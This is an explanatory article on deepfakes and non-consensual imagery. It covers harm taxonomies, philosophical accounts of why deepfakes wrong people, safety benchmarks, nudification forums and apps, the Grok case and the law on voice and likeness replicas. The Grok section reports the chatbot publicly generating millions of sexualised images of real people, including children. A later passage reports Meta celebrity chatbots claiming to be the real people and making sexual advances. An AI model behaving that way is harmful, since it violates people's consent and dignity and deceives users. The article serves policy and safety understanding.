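# Violations of personal integrity by generative AI: likeness, identity and non-consensual imagery

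## What counts as a violation of personal integrity

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of text, images, sound and video, and produce new material of the same kinds. Many can imitate a particular person's face, voice or writing style. The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who, in 2017, used machine learning to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. It now covers any realistic image, video or recording, made or altered by AI, in which a real person appears to do or say something they did not. Forgers doctored photographs long before AI, but good results took expertise. Making a deepfake today takes a few photographs or a few seconds of speech, and almost no skill.

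The term "violation of personal integrity" appears in a taxonomy of harms that Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Developers were testing their systems for different risks in different ways, which made results hard to compare and left some risks untested, so the team proposed a common framework. To count the tests that already existed, they merged earlier lists of harms into six areas: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. Violation of personal integrity falls under human autonomy and integrity, along with manipulation, overreliance on AI and the misappropriation of people's work.

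The appendix defines the violation as "Non-consensual use of one's personal identity or likeness for unauthorised purposes", and gives commercial purposes as an instance in brackets. Its example is "Generating a deepfake image, video, or audio of someone without their consent". Neither the definition nor the example requires the fake to fool anybody, be sexual, or cause the person to lose money or standing.

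Likeness means the features by which others recognise a particular person. Courts have dealt with the idea since at least 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews the leading Western cases and finds no objective test in them. Likeness depends on whether viewers would take the depiction for that person. When a man sued the rapper Cardi B over an album cover that showed his back tattoos on a model whose face is out of sight, the court treated his identifiability as a question for a jury. The paper limits likeness to visual features. The 2023 definition is wider, since its example includes audio, and people do recognise their friends by voice.

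A face swap always contains the real person's face, but a wholly synthetic picture may resemble someone only in part, which makes it harder to decide whether it counts as a violation. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that existing guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be or which features count.

Consent means the person's permission for the specific use. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to every use of it, and an actor who lets a studio make him look younger in one film has not agreed to appear in an advertisement. Cloning a voice is not a violation when the person consents, as when people who have lost their speech to a degenerative illness use AI to recreate their own voice.

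### Neighbouring harms

Several acts that look like violations of personal integrity have other homes in the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues.

| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of personal integrity | Use of identity or likeness without consent | A deepfake of someone who did not agree to it |
| Fraud | Scams, forgery and cheating | Imitating a trusted person's voice to get bank details |
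| Defamation | Slander and false accusations | Real footage with synthetic audio that attributes false statements to someone |
| Privacy infringement | Leaking or correctly inferring personal facts | Giving away someone's address and card number |
| Toxic content | Material that breaks community standards | Child abuse imagery |
| Misappropriation and exploitation | Use of content or data without consent or fair pay | Training an image model on an artist's work |

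Some of these distinctions are easy to defend. A privacy leak reveals true information about a person, while a deepfake usually fabricates something about them. Child abuse imagery is a separate category because no consent could make it acceptable, and because some legal definitions cover it even when it depicts no real child. Training a model on a painter's work uses the work but not the painter's likeness.

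Other categories overlap in practice. Suppose a caller uses a few seconds of a woman's recorded speech to clone her voice, then telephones her father, says in her voice that she has caused a drunken crash, and asks for bail money. The father pays and is a victim of fraud. His daughter has lost no money, but someone has used her voice without her consent, and that remains true even if her father hangs up or his bank refunds him. The story about drunk driving may also defame her. If the caller got the father's number and her travel plans from a chatbot, the privacy of both has been infringed too. The 2023 table would list the call under fraud, which accurately describes what happened to the father but omits the daughter.

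A later study from Google DeepMind and its sister company Jigsaw, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), handles this better because it separates means from goals. It defines impersonation as using AI to act in a real person's name in real time, and appropriated likeness as using AI to produce a fixed depiction of a real person, such as a doctored photograph. Sexual images of adults are a separate category. Goals, such as fraud or harassment, are listed separately. The call to the father is then impersonation for fraud, a description that covers both the person impersonated and the father. In 191 cases of misuse that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024, manipulation of human likeness was among the most common tactics. Press reports favour conspicuous cases, so the count probably misses much private abuse.

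### Why it wrongs the person

The definition does not say what makes the act wrong. Deception explains much of what is wrong with forged political speeches, because fakes give their audience false beliefs and, as they multiply, people can no longer use recordings to check what others tell them. It explains sexual deepfakes poorly. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the tools used to make them, reports that these images often carry a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption denying that they show the person depicted. The woman in a labelled video still seems to have a complaint against its maker. Labels disappear when someone clips and reposts a video, but the fault for that deception lies with whoever removed the label.

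Defining a violation by harm to the person, above all to reputation, includes more cases. For example, someone can lose their job over a sexual fake even if it is labelled as fake. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses into seven groups: reputational harm, sexual harm, child abuse imagery, threats to security such as extortion, misrepresentation of someone's culture or identity, misinformation, and "illocutionary" harm. In illocutionary harm, a concept from the philosophers Rini and Cohen, a fake forces its target to speak up and publicly deny something that never happened. Bariach and colleagues also include private people who must ask one platform after another to remove a fake. In their analysis, most of the seven harms arise only when the image is distributed, since whoever generates it knows it is fake, but sexual images are one of the exceptions.

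A fake that is never shared is a hard case for anyone who thinks fakes are wrong only because of the damage they do. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman imagined someone making a pornographic deepfake from pictures that the subject put online, using technology which guarantees that neither the subject nor anyone else will ever learn of it. Öhman expects most people to judge this wrong anyway. His explanation is that the private file gets its moral significance from being part of a society-wide system that reduces women to sexual objects.

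In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) objects that the same deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual man would wrong him too. Kirkpatrick grants that objectification, which is part of Öhman's account, may still explain why the practice is worse for women. But a theory of pornography does little to explain the wrong done to the daughter whose voice the caller cloned.

Kirkpatrick's alternative is that a deepfake usurps a person's authority over their own image. The argument runs as follows.

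1. An act can wrong someone without harming them. A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no trace wrongs the owner, and so does a friend who promises never to photograph someone and then does it in secret.
2. An interest in authority explains these wrongs. It matters to people, for its own sake, that they decide what others may do with what is theirs.
3. This interest extends to face and voice, because people act in public through them. Each person has an interest in being the sole author of the performances that bear their identity.
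4. A deepfake uses the person's biometric data, the measurable features of face, body or voice, as raw material for a new performance.
5. Whoever makes one without permission therefore takes over an authority that belongs to the person, and wrongs them whatever the consequences.

Kirkpatrick's argument relies heavily on an analogy. A owes B £50 and means to pay. B steals A's chequebook, forges A's signature on a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The cheque is accurate about the debt and B gets only what he is due, yet he has wronged A, because only A had the standing to authorise the payment. In Kirkpatrick's parallel case, someone re-enacts a pornographic actor's published scene frame by frame with a body double and uses AI to add the actor's face. Viewers learn nothing false about what the actor has done. The case is also a problem for two other rivals to Kirkpatrick's account. Adrienne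 de Ruiter treats deepfakes as a kind of plagiarism of a person's digital persona, and Story and Jenkins appeal to a right that nobody tamper with one's social identity. The re-enactment leaves the actor's social identity unchanged.

The third step is the most open to doubt. There are settled rules about who owns land and cheques, but not about how far a person owns their appearance. The argument is best judged by what it implies in particular cases.

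On this view, a labelled fake is still wrong, because disclosing that it is fake does not authorise it. This is the view's clearest advantage over the deception account.

According to Kirkpatrick, a hobbyist who paints a celebrity from a photograph does no wrong because the painter interprets the subject through their own skill, whereas a deepfake simulates the subject. This distinction protects portraiture, but it also seems to permit a photorealistic nude of a neighbour painted by hand, while it may prohibit a clumsy AI sketch of the same neighbour.

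Kirkpatrick's example of political satire is a crude cartoon of a politician, which counts as depiction and is therefore allowed. An AI video with the same joke uses the politician's face as raw material, so it is wrong under the argument even if every viewer finds it funny and none believes it. Someone who wants to permit such videos needs a further premise, such as that the public's interest in mocking the powerful can outweigh a politician's authority over their image.

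Kirkpatrick counts the "revival" of dead actors on screen as a benefit, provided that the relevant permissions exist. That argument works for an actor who signed a contract while alive. It doesn't settle the case of an actor who left no instructions, because the actor no longer has a will for the fake to bypass, and someone would have to show that authority over the likeness passes to heirs or outlasts its holder. The reputation account handles this case better, since people can still damage a dead person's reputation.

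**Private deepfakes.** The opposing view is that a private deepfake is only a sexual fantasy made with technology, and so harmless. Story and Jenkins lean toward this view. They do not find it obvious that making a deepfake and keeping it private is inherently wrong. Kirkpatrick replies that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy, is an object in the world made from another person's data. But a private drawing is also an object, and Kirkpatrick allows it, so the argument depends on the use of biometric data, which is the point the other side disputes. Kirkpatrick concedes a "genuine intuition stalemate". A more practical answer is that the guarantee in Öhman's case does not exist in reality. Files can leak, so keeping a deepfake exposes its subject to a risk that a daydream does not create.

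The authority account matches the 2023 definition most closely, since both depend on consent. It also has the most demanding consequences, because it implies that the offence is complete once the image exists. Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, drew that conclusion after people used the chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs in the winter of 2025–26, and called for a "right not to be generated". On a pure harm account, lawmakers could leave most makers of such images alone and pursue distributors.

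### Testing AI systems for this harm

An authorised deepfake and an unauthorised one can be identical, so testing the AI system alone can show only that a violation is possible. This is a good reason to apply the three-layer framework that Weidinger and colleagues proposed. Capability tests show whether the system will depict a named person or undress someone in an uploaded photograph. Human interaction tests examine how people use the system or respond to its output, for example whether they mistake a cloned voice for the real one. Studies of systemic impact cover effects across a society, such as who becomes a target and whether people withdraw their pictures from public view.

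The team's October 2023 survey of the field found few evaluations for human autonomy and integrity harms. Three quarters of all evaluations concerned text. Across all areas of harm, the team found four audio evaluations and none for video. Bariach and colleagues noted that the framework did not propose testing whether models can generate likenesses. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) still found that most safety evaluations covered the model but not its context. Video tests appeared that year. *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) included a category for public figures, and none of the four video generators it covered had specific measures to detect public figures.

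*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested fourteen image generators with 1,809 prompts, 414 of them about celebrities and the rest about fictional characters and logos. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused no prompts. The commercial models refused between about 1% of prompts (Stability AI) and about half (Amazon's Titan Image G2). Of the five prompt categories, celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate but produced recognisable results least often. In a sample of 56 attempts to generate the actor Daniel Craig, the models refused 7 and produced a recognisable likeness in 19. These rates are rough, because the automatic detector used to measure them was right only 68% of the time on a separate set of images.

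Asking for a celebrity by name tests whether the model learned that face in training. An app that undresses the person in an uploaded photograph doesn't need that knowledge. Two other studies come closer to testing this danger. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five video generators with 392 pairs of a starting image and an instruction, and in most pairs each part was innocent on its own. On a scale where higher means less safe, scores ran from 19 to 49 for privacy and identity, and from 10 to 51 for celebrities and politics. The models were old by the time of publication, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, but the same method can be used to test them. Mai and colleagues cite an audit that asked 155 face-swap services to put a face into a nude image; 70% did so. They explain that such audits are rare because the test itself may create an illegal image,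 the defence that England and Wales have legislated for approved testers is not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent.

The best evidence on human interaction concerns voices. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs with two genuine recordings of one person from different occasions, 59% of pairs with a genuine recording and an AI clone of the same person, and 26% of pairs with two different people. A clone thus comes fairly close to passing for another recording of its source. However, listeners could not identify the speaker in nearly four fifths of the trials, so the result does not transfer directly to people who know the voice well, such as the speaker's parents. The study also did not ask listeners whether a recording was genuine.

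Evidence on systemic impact comes mostly from counting real cases, as Marchal and colleagues did using press reports. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, found that about three quarters of requests were for images of non-celebrities. A benchmark made up of famous names measures little of the risk to non-celebrities.

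## Sexual images made without consent: how they are made, who is targeted and what harm follows

Makers of sexual deepfakes once needed a lot of footage of their target, so they mostly chose celebrities. Software can now make these images from a single photograph, and the 4chan users who ask for nude pictures of non-celebrities rely on it.

### How people make them

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
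|---|---|---|
| Face-swapping | A sexual video and a lot of footage of the target's face | The same video with the target's face |
| Fine-tuning on one person | About 20 photographs of the target | A model that can make any number of new images of them |
| Undressing | One photograph | The same photograph with the clothes removed |
| Animating a still | One photograph | A sexual video a few seconds long |

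Face-swapping software learns a face from many frames and fits it onto a performer in an existing video. Using it took considerable expertise, so a small number of people made most of the material. One of the largest sites for these videos hosted 43,000 of them, depicting 3,800 people, at its peak in 2023, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The site closed in May 2025.

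Fine-tuning lets an abuser depict someone whose face an image generator did not learn in its original training. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters on photographs of the target. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) showed that 20 photographs can be enough. Anyone with the same base model can then load a file of these parameters and depict the same person without repeating the training.

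These files still mostly depict famous women. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found 156 on 4chan between June and November 2025, depicting 141 female celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the study of a 4chan board in early 2026, found 864, of which 98.6% depicted female celebrities. Deletion does little to stop them, because almost all the sexual models that the board's users shared came from one archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once.

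An undressing model edits a photograph to make the person in it appear naked, leaving the face and background unchanged. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* dates the first app for this to around 2019, and paid services have since developed. Gibson and colleagues audited 20 nudification websites in 2025 and found that customers needed only to upload a picture and click. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites the audit's finding that some services charge as little as six cents an image.

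Video is the newest form of this imagery. The user supplies a still image and a description, and the model animates the person in the image. Three quarters of the videos on the 4chan board lasted between five and eight seconds, which matches the standard output of popular video models. A video costs more to generate than a picture, about 17 times as much in one commercial price list, which probably explains why still images remain more common.

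### One forum over 41 days

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, researchers at a German computer-security institute collected the board's archived threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. The 3,661 threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files. Software discarded non-sexual images, identified those that AI had generated entirely, and then looked for real photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothes. That left 15,902 images. Of 200 videos the researchers checked by hand, more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, so they counted all 8,203 videos. The total was 24,105 items, 34% of them video.

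The detector for altered clothing was tested the least, on only 42 images. It contributed about a tenth of the items, so even if it made serious errors, the total would not change much.

People who are not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items (60.3% of the videos and 53.5% of the images). Anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform counted as a celebrity, so that group includes minor influencers. Two AI agents sorted the items, and they were right on 88% of a test set of 100 images. If that error rate holds for the whole collection and every mistake ran in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%. They are therefore likely, but not certain, to be the majority.

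The abstract compares this figure with "only 4.7% in prior studies" and describes the difference as a shift. The paper never names the studies behind the 4.7%, and the earlier research it discusses looked at different kinds of site. One was a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, so few private people would appear there. Others were public libraries of fine-tuned models, where models of famous women attract many users but almost nobody uses models of private people. Showing a change over time would require counts from the same forum in two different years.

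The 2026 data offer better support for a shift. The image model most often used for fine-tuning made 36% of the celebrity images and 18% of the others, as we would expect if fine-tuning favours celebrities because they have so many photographs online. Video needs only one still of a person, and the leading video model made 61% of the celebrity clips and 71% of the rest. This fits the idea that single-photograph methods made it possible to target private people, although the data cover only one point in time.

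The researchers also conclude that users are targeting people in their own social circles. Their classifier cannot distinguish a colleague from a stranger whose picture someone found online. They base this conclusion partly on the threads, where some of the people who make the images set rules for requests. One accepted only people from real life, and only if they were Asian. Another asked for the woman's name and how the requester knew her, and said that requesters who gave more detail were more likely to get an image.

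Requests for non-celebrities were about as likely to succeed as requests for celebrities. The researchers identified 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% of them to an image of the same person in the same thread. The rate was 21.7% for non-celebrities and 25.2% for celebrities. The matching software needs a clear face, so the real success rate is probably higher.

Sixty-one users who posted under a name produced 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and one of them produced 780. About 91% of posts were anonymous, so nobody can tell how the rest were divided among makers. Requests surged whenever the most prolific maker opened a thread. The researchers take this as evidence that makers create demand, but some of the requests may have come from people who already wanted images and were waiting for someone able to make them.

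Of the 61 makers, 17 also gave others practical guidance in threads. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments on another part of 4chan and linked members who teach to 56.3% of the cases in which someone went on to create images. Those newcomers might have continued without a teacher. Many members also knew that laws prohibited what they were doing and were unconcerned.

Open-weight models made most of the material whose origin could be traced. Two families of image models accounted for about 58% of the fully synthetic pictures, and one video model for 66.5% of the clips. These figures depend on a commercial detector's estimates of the source and exclude photographs in which AI changed only the clothes. The pattern is still strong enough to matter for policy, because a company that releases a model's weights can no longer see or filter what people do with it.

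### Apps and websites

Studies of public forums miss the images that people make in an app and keep or share privately, but they do show where some of the apps' customers come from. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on Reddit, many of them in promotional posts, while technical discussion took place mainly on 4chan.

Some of these apps are available in Apple's and Google's app stores, although both companies prohibit them. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*. Its staff created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. They searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that came up for each term, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

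The accounts could get 135 apps that would undress the woman or put her into sexual material. Parental controls did not prevent this, because both stores based age ratings on the developers' own descriptions. The stores blocked the most obvious search words but showed the boy advertisements for nudification apps.

According to the report, the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals are a poor measure of how much nudification takes place, because they cover everyone who installed each app for any purpose, and some of the search terms describe ordinary photo and video editing. The finding about access is much more reliable, since the testers gained access by doing what a teenager would do.

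Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and tightened its rule against hidden features. Google suspended apps that broke its policy. Apps that the stores had removed still worked on the test phones.

### The Grok case

Until late 2025, someone who wanted a nude fake generally had to find a forum or a specialised service. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought nudification to X, a large social network with the same owner. Users could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, put them in a bikini or change their pose, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Reports surfaced in May 2025, and by late December the practice had become widely popular.

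On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, Conger and colleagues report. Many users requested images meant to degrade the people in them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes a bikini added to an image of the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed, and a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

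The figures that news reports repeat most often, 3 million sexualised images in 11 days and 23,000 of children, are estimates from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (January 2026) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 of those as likely to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the totals when these counts are scaled up to all the images Grok posted: 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

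The larger number is statistically reliable because the sample contained so many cases. The number for children is less certain because it rests on a count of 101, which could easily have been 80 or 120 by chance. That gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for uncertainty in judging age from a picture.

A bigger problem is that the group's total is not a count of violations. The group counted any image that showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, and did not determine consent. The total therefore includes images of people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk apparently did. It also omits everything that users made privately in Grok's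 own app. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used that app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

The New York Times used a different method and reached a lower figure. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Neither team established whether the people shown had consented, but both estimated that the sexualised images numbered in the millions.

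X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January. About a week later it barred everyone from using the account to put real people into revealing clothing. X applied other blocks only where such images are illegal. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

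Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by 1 February. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the company announced or promised new safeguards.

**Investigations.** Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Other cases are moving more slowly.

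Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its case on 12 January. The case covers X but not xAI because the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom little power over standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) explains. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the child-protection duties without making a finding on them, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). By then, X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional decision on illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

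The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act had produced no outcome by early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. This argument seems hard to rebut, since Grok published its pictures on X itself.

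Paris prosecutors widened an existing criminal investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes and searched its offices in February. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. On 7 May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

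**Lawsuits.** The main question in the American suits is whether the company or the user is responsible for an image. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users and misled consumers about its safety (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action in California, and in September the judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it generates (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

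xAI has put the opposite case in a suit of its own. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first action against a user, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes*. A user who makes such an image is plainly at fault, but that does not clear a company that could have blocked the request. SpaceX itself has put a price on the risk: its stock-market filing estimated the legal exposure connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

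### The people in the pictures

We cannot tell from the number of images how many people they show. Medeiros and colleagues note that since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using nudification tools on classmates, with at least 600 identified victims. A single North American case involves more than 60 alleged victims. In 2025 the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation received over 30,000 reports of users trying to generate abuse material. That figure measures attempts rather than children, because one user can account for several reports and an attempt may fail.

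The school figures are minimums because they include only cases that came to light. They can't be used to estimate the share of teenagers affected, let alone adults. Surveys that ask people whether anyone has made such an image of them miss the many targets who don't know. On the 4chan board, for example, pictures of non-celebrities rarely left the thread in which they first appeared, so the people shown may never have found out.

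Accounts from the Grok case describe harm, but they cannot show how often victims leave a job, miss school or suffer lasting distress. One woman wrote to Grok on 5 January, under a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had altered a photograph of her as a child, and she sued xAI ten days later. Three teenagers in Tennessee are also suing. Abusers had taken one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs, made illegal sexual images from them and spread the results online. Her case shows that an ordinary school portrait is now enough to expose someone to this abuse.

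The targets on X included Sweden's deputy prime minister and the former US vice president Kamala Harris, and in June a British member of parliament, Jess Asato, sued over fake sexualised images of her. Women in politics have reason to fear this kind of attack, but the number of images does not show how many have stepped back from public life because of it.

29% of the sexualised images of children in the January sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it, so a victim who gets a post removed may still find the picture in circulation.

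Victims who go to court risk having their names attached to the images. xAI tried to make the women in the California class action reveal their identities. In July the judge refused and found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports.

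## Imitating a person's face, voice or character

People also use AI to imitate others for non-sexual purposes, such as selling supplements or making friends laugh. A digital replica is an AI-generated imitation of a particular person's face, voice or performance. Impersonation means presenting AI output as the words, acts or presence of a real person. The two often occur together, but a chatbot that answers in a dead poet's name impersonates the poet in text without replicating their face or voice.

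Impersonation can harm both the person imitated and the person deceived, like the daughter and father in the bail-money call. Fraud law protects the person deceived, so most of the debate about new rights concerns the person imitated.

### How the imitation works

A voice-cloning system is trained on many hours of recordings of many speakers to turn text into speech. To clone someone, the user uploads a short recording. One part of the system converts it into a list of numbers representing what is distinctive about the voice, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. Another part uses those numbers to generate speech in that voice from any text. A few seconds of audio can be enough because the system already has a general model of speech and needs only information about how this speaker differs from others. With a longer recording, the user can retrain part of the model on that voice, which usually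 captures the speaker's rhythm and habits better. Related software converts a caller's voice into someone else's in real time.

A chatbot's maker can usually give it a real person's name and manner without training the language model further. The maker writes instructions that the model receives before each conversation, including the name, a short biography, some opinions and a few typical phrases. If the person is a film star, the model has probably already been trained on many of their interviews. The maker can also add old messages or emails for the model to copy, which helps when imitating a private person. A portrait and a cloned voice make the imitation more convincing. The chatbot has no access to the person's thoughts, so it invents remarks in their name when the supplied facts don't cover a topic.

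### Four kinds of case

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who studies children's health, had found 14 TikTok videos that year in which he seemed to recommend products with unproven benefits, one of them for a supposed side effect of the menopause. The makers had altered footage of public events where he had agreed to speak, but not to advertise anything. The videos put his professional reputation at risk, and viewers who trusted them risked their money and perhaps their health. The supplement company that the videos promoted denied any connection with them, and TikTok took about six weeks to remove them after he complained. The American Medical Association supports a federal law on replicas partly because people already use AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments (*Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act;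 AMA urges Congressional approval*).

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage agreed to make recordings for clients on the freelance website Fiverr, who paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. According to their lawsuit, the clients told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research and Sage that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors allege that the clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, and that Lovo then offered clones of their voices to its customers under other names. If so, they lost licence fees and future work, since a customer who has the clone need not hire the actor. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates it. The judge let the actors continue with claims for breach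 of contract and claims under the state's laws on consumer protection and commercial use of a person's identity. The ruling did not decide whether Lovo had done what they allege.

Reuters found in August 2025 that dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms used the names and likenesses of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and Scarlett Johansson without permission. Users had made many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three. In weeks of testing, the bots often insisted that they were the real celebrities, and they routinely made sexual advances. The celebrities had no control over what the bots said in their names, and some users may have believed they were talking to the real people. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story appeared. Chatbots can also imitate dead people, who cannot object. In 2024 an American father discovered that someone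 had used the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter, murdered in 2006, for a chatbot on Character.AI. The company removed it after the family objected.

Other replicas place people in scenes that never happened. OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, and one early video showed the actor Bryan Cranston taking a selfie with Michael Jackson, who died in 2009. Cranston, who had not given the app permission to use his likeness, took the matter to the actors' union. In October, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, had a similar experience, but without a similar resolution. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) describes how someone took a picture she had taken herself and chosen to publish on her profile, and turned it into a video in which she appears to speak. She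 objects that someone manipulated her body and face into something that is not her, and says that a "satire" label at the end would not change this.

Only the Lovo dispute is mainly about money. In the other cases, a licence fee would not have remedied the harm, because the people imitated did not want the replica to exist.

### Opt-in and opt-out

OpenAI's video generator Sora required living people's permission before depicting them (opt-in), but let users depict historical figures until someone complained (opt-out). Living people opted in by recording their own face and voice, and could then choose which other users could include them in videos. After users made videos that degraded Martin Luther King, OpenAI blocked depictions of him at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could also ask for an exclusion.

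An opt-out rule counts silence as permission, which works tolerably for a film star with an agent but badly for almost everyone else. A retired teacher who has never heard of a service has had no chance to refuse. Even if she hears of one, she would have to find all the others and perhaps send each of them a picture of her face so that it could recognise her.

An opt-in rule correctly treats a woman's silence as a refusal, but the service still has to detect that a video would show her. It can block a list of famous names, yet it can't tell that a photograph uploaded by her neighbour shows someone who never agreed. The rule protects her only if the service rejects every photograph or recording of a real person unless that person completes a live check. The service can run this check without identifying her. The drawback is that requiring it also stops people from animating an old photograph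 of their grandparents.

The dead can't opt in, so a strict opt-in rule would ban replicas of Julius Caesar as well as of someone who died last week. A sensible compromise would be to end the ban a set number of years after death. But a company's rule binds only that company, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore it. Supporters of a legal right want one that everyone must respect.

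### A right over one's own replica

American states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their name, image and often voice. Goodyear, in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, traces it to the late nineteenth century, when amateurs with portable Kodak cameras photographed people without permission and newspapers printed the results. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded in 1890 with an article arguing for a right to privacy, from which the right of publicity grew. At first the right of publicity protected dignity as well as income. During the twentieth century, and especially after a Supreme Court decision in 1977, courts increasingly treated it as intellectual property and tied it to commercial use. In that narrow form, it covers false advertisements but not humiliating videos made without a profit motive.

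Goodyear wants courts to restore the older purpose. The argument depends on Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. A victim who sues for defamation can therefore rarely hold the platform that spreads the fake liable. Intellectual property claims are exempt, but copyright and trademark law do not address injured dignity. The right of publicity has features of both privacy and property law. If courts accept it as intellectual property, a platform that learns of an unauthorised replica would have to remove it or risk liability. Appeal courts disagree on whether it qualifies. One refused to exempt publicity claims in 2007, and another exempted them in 2021.

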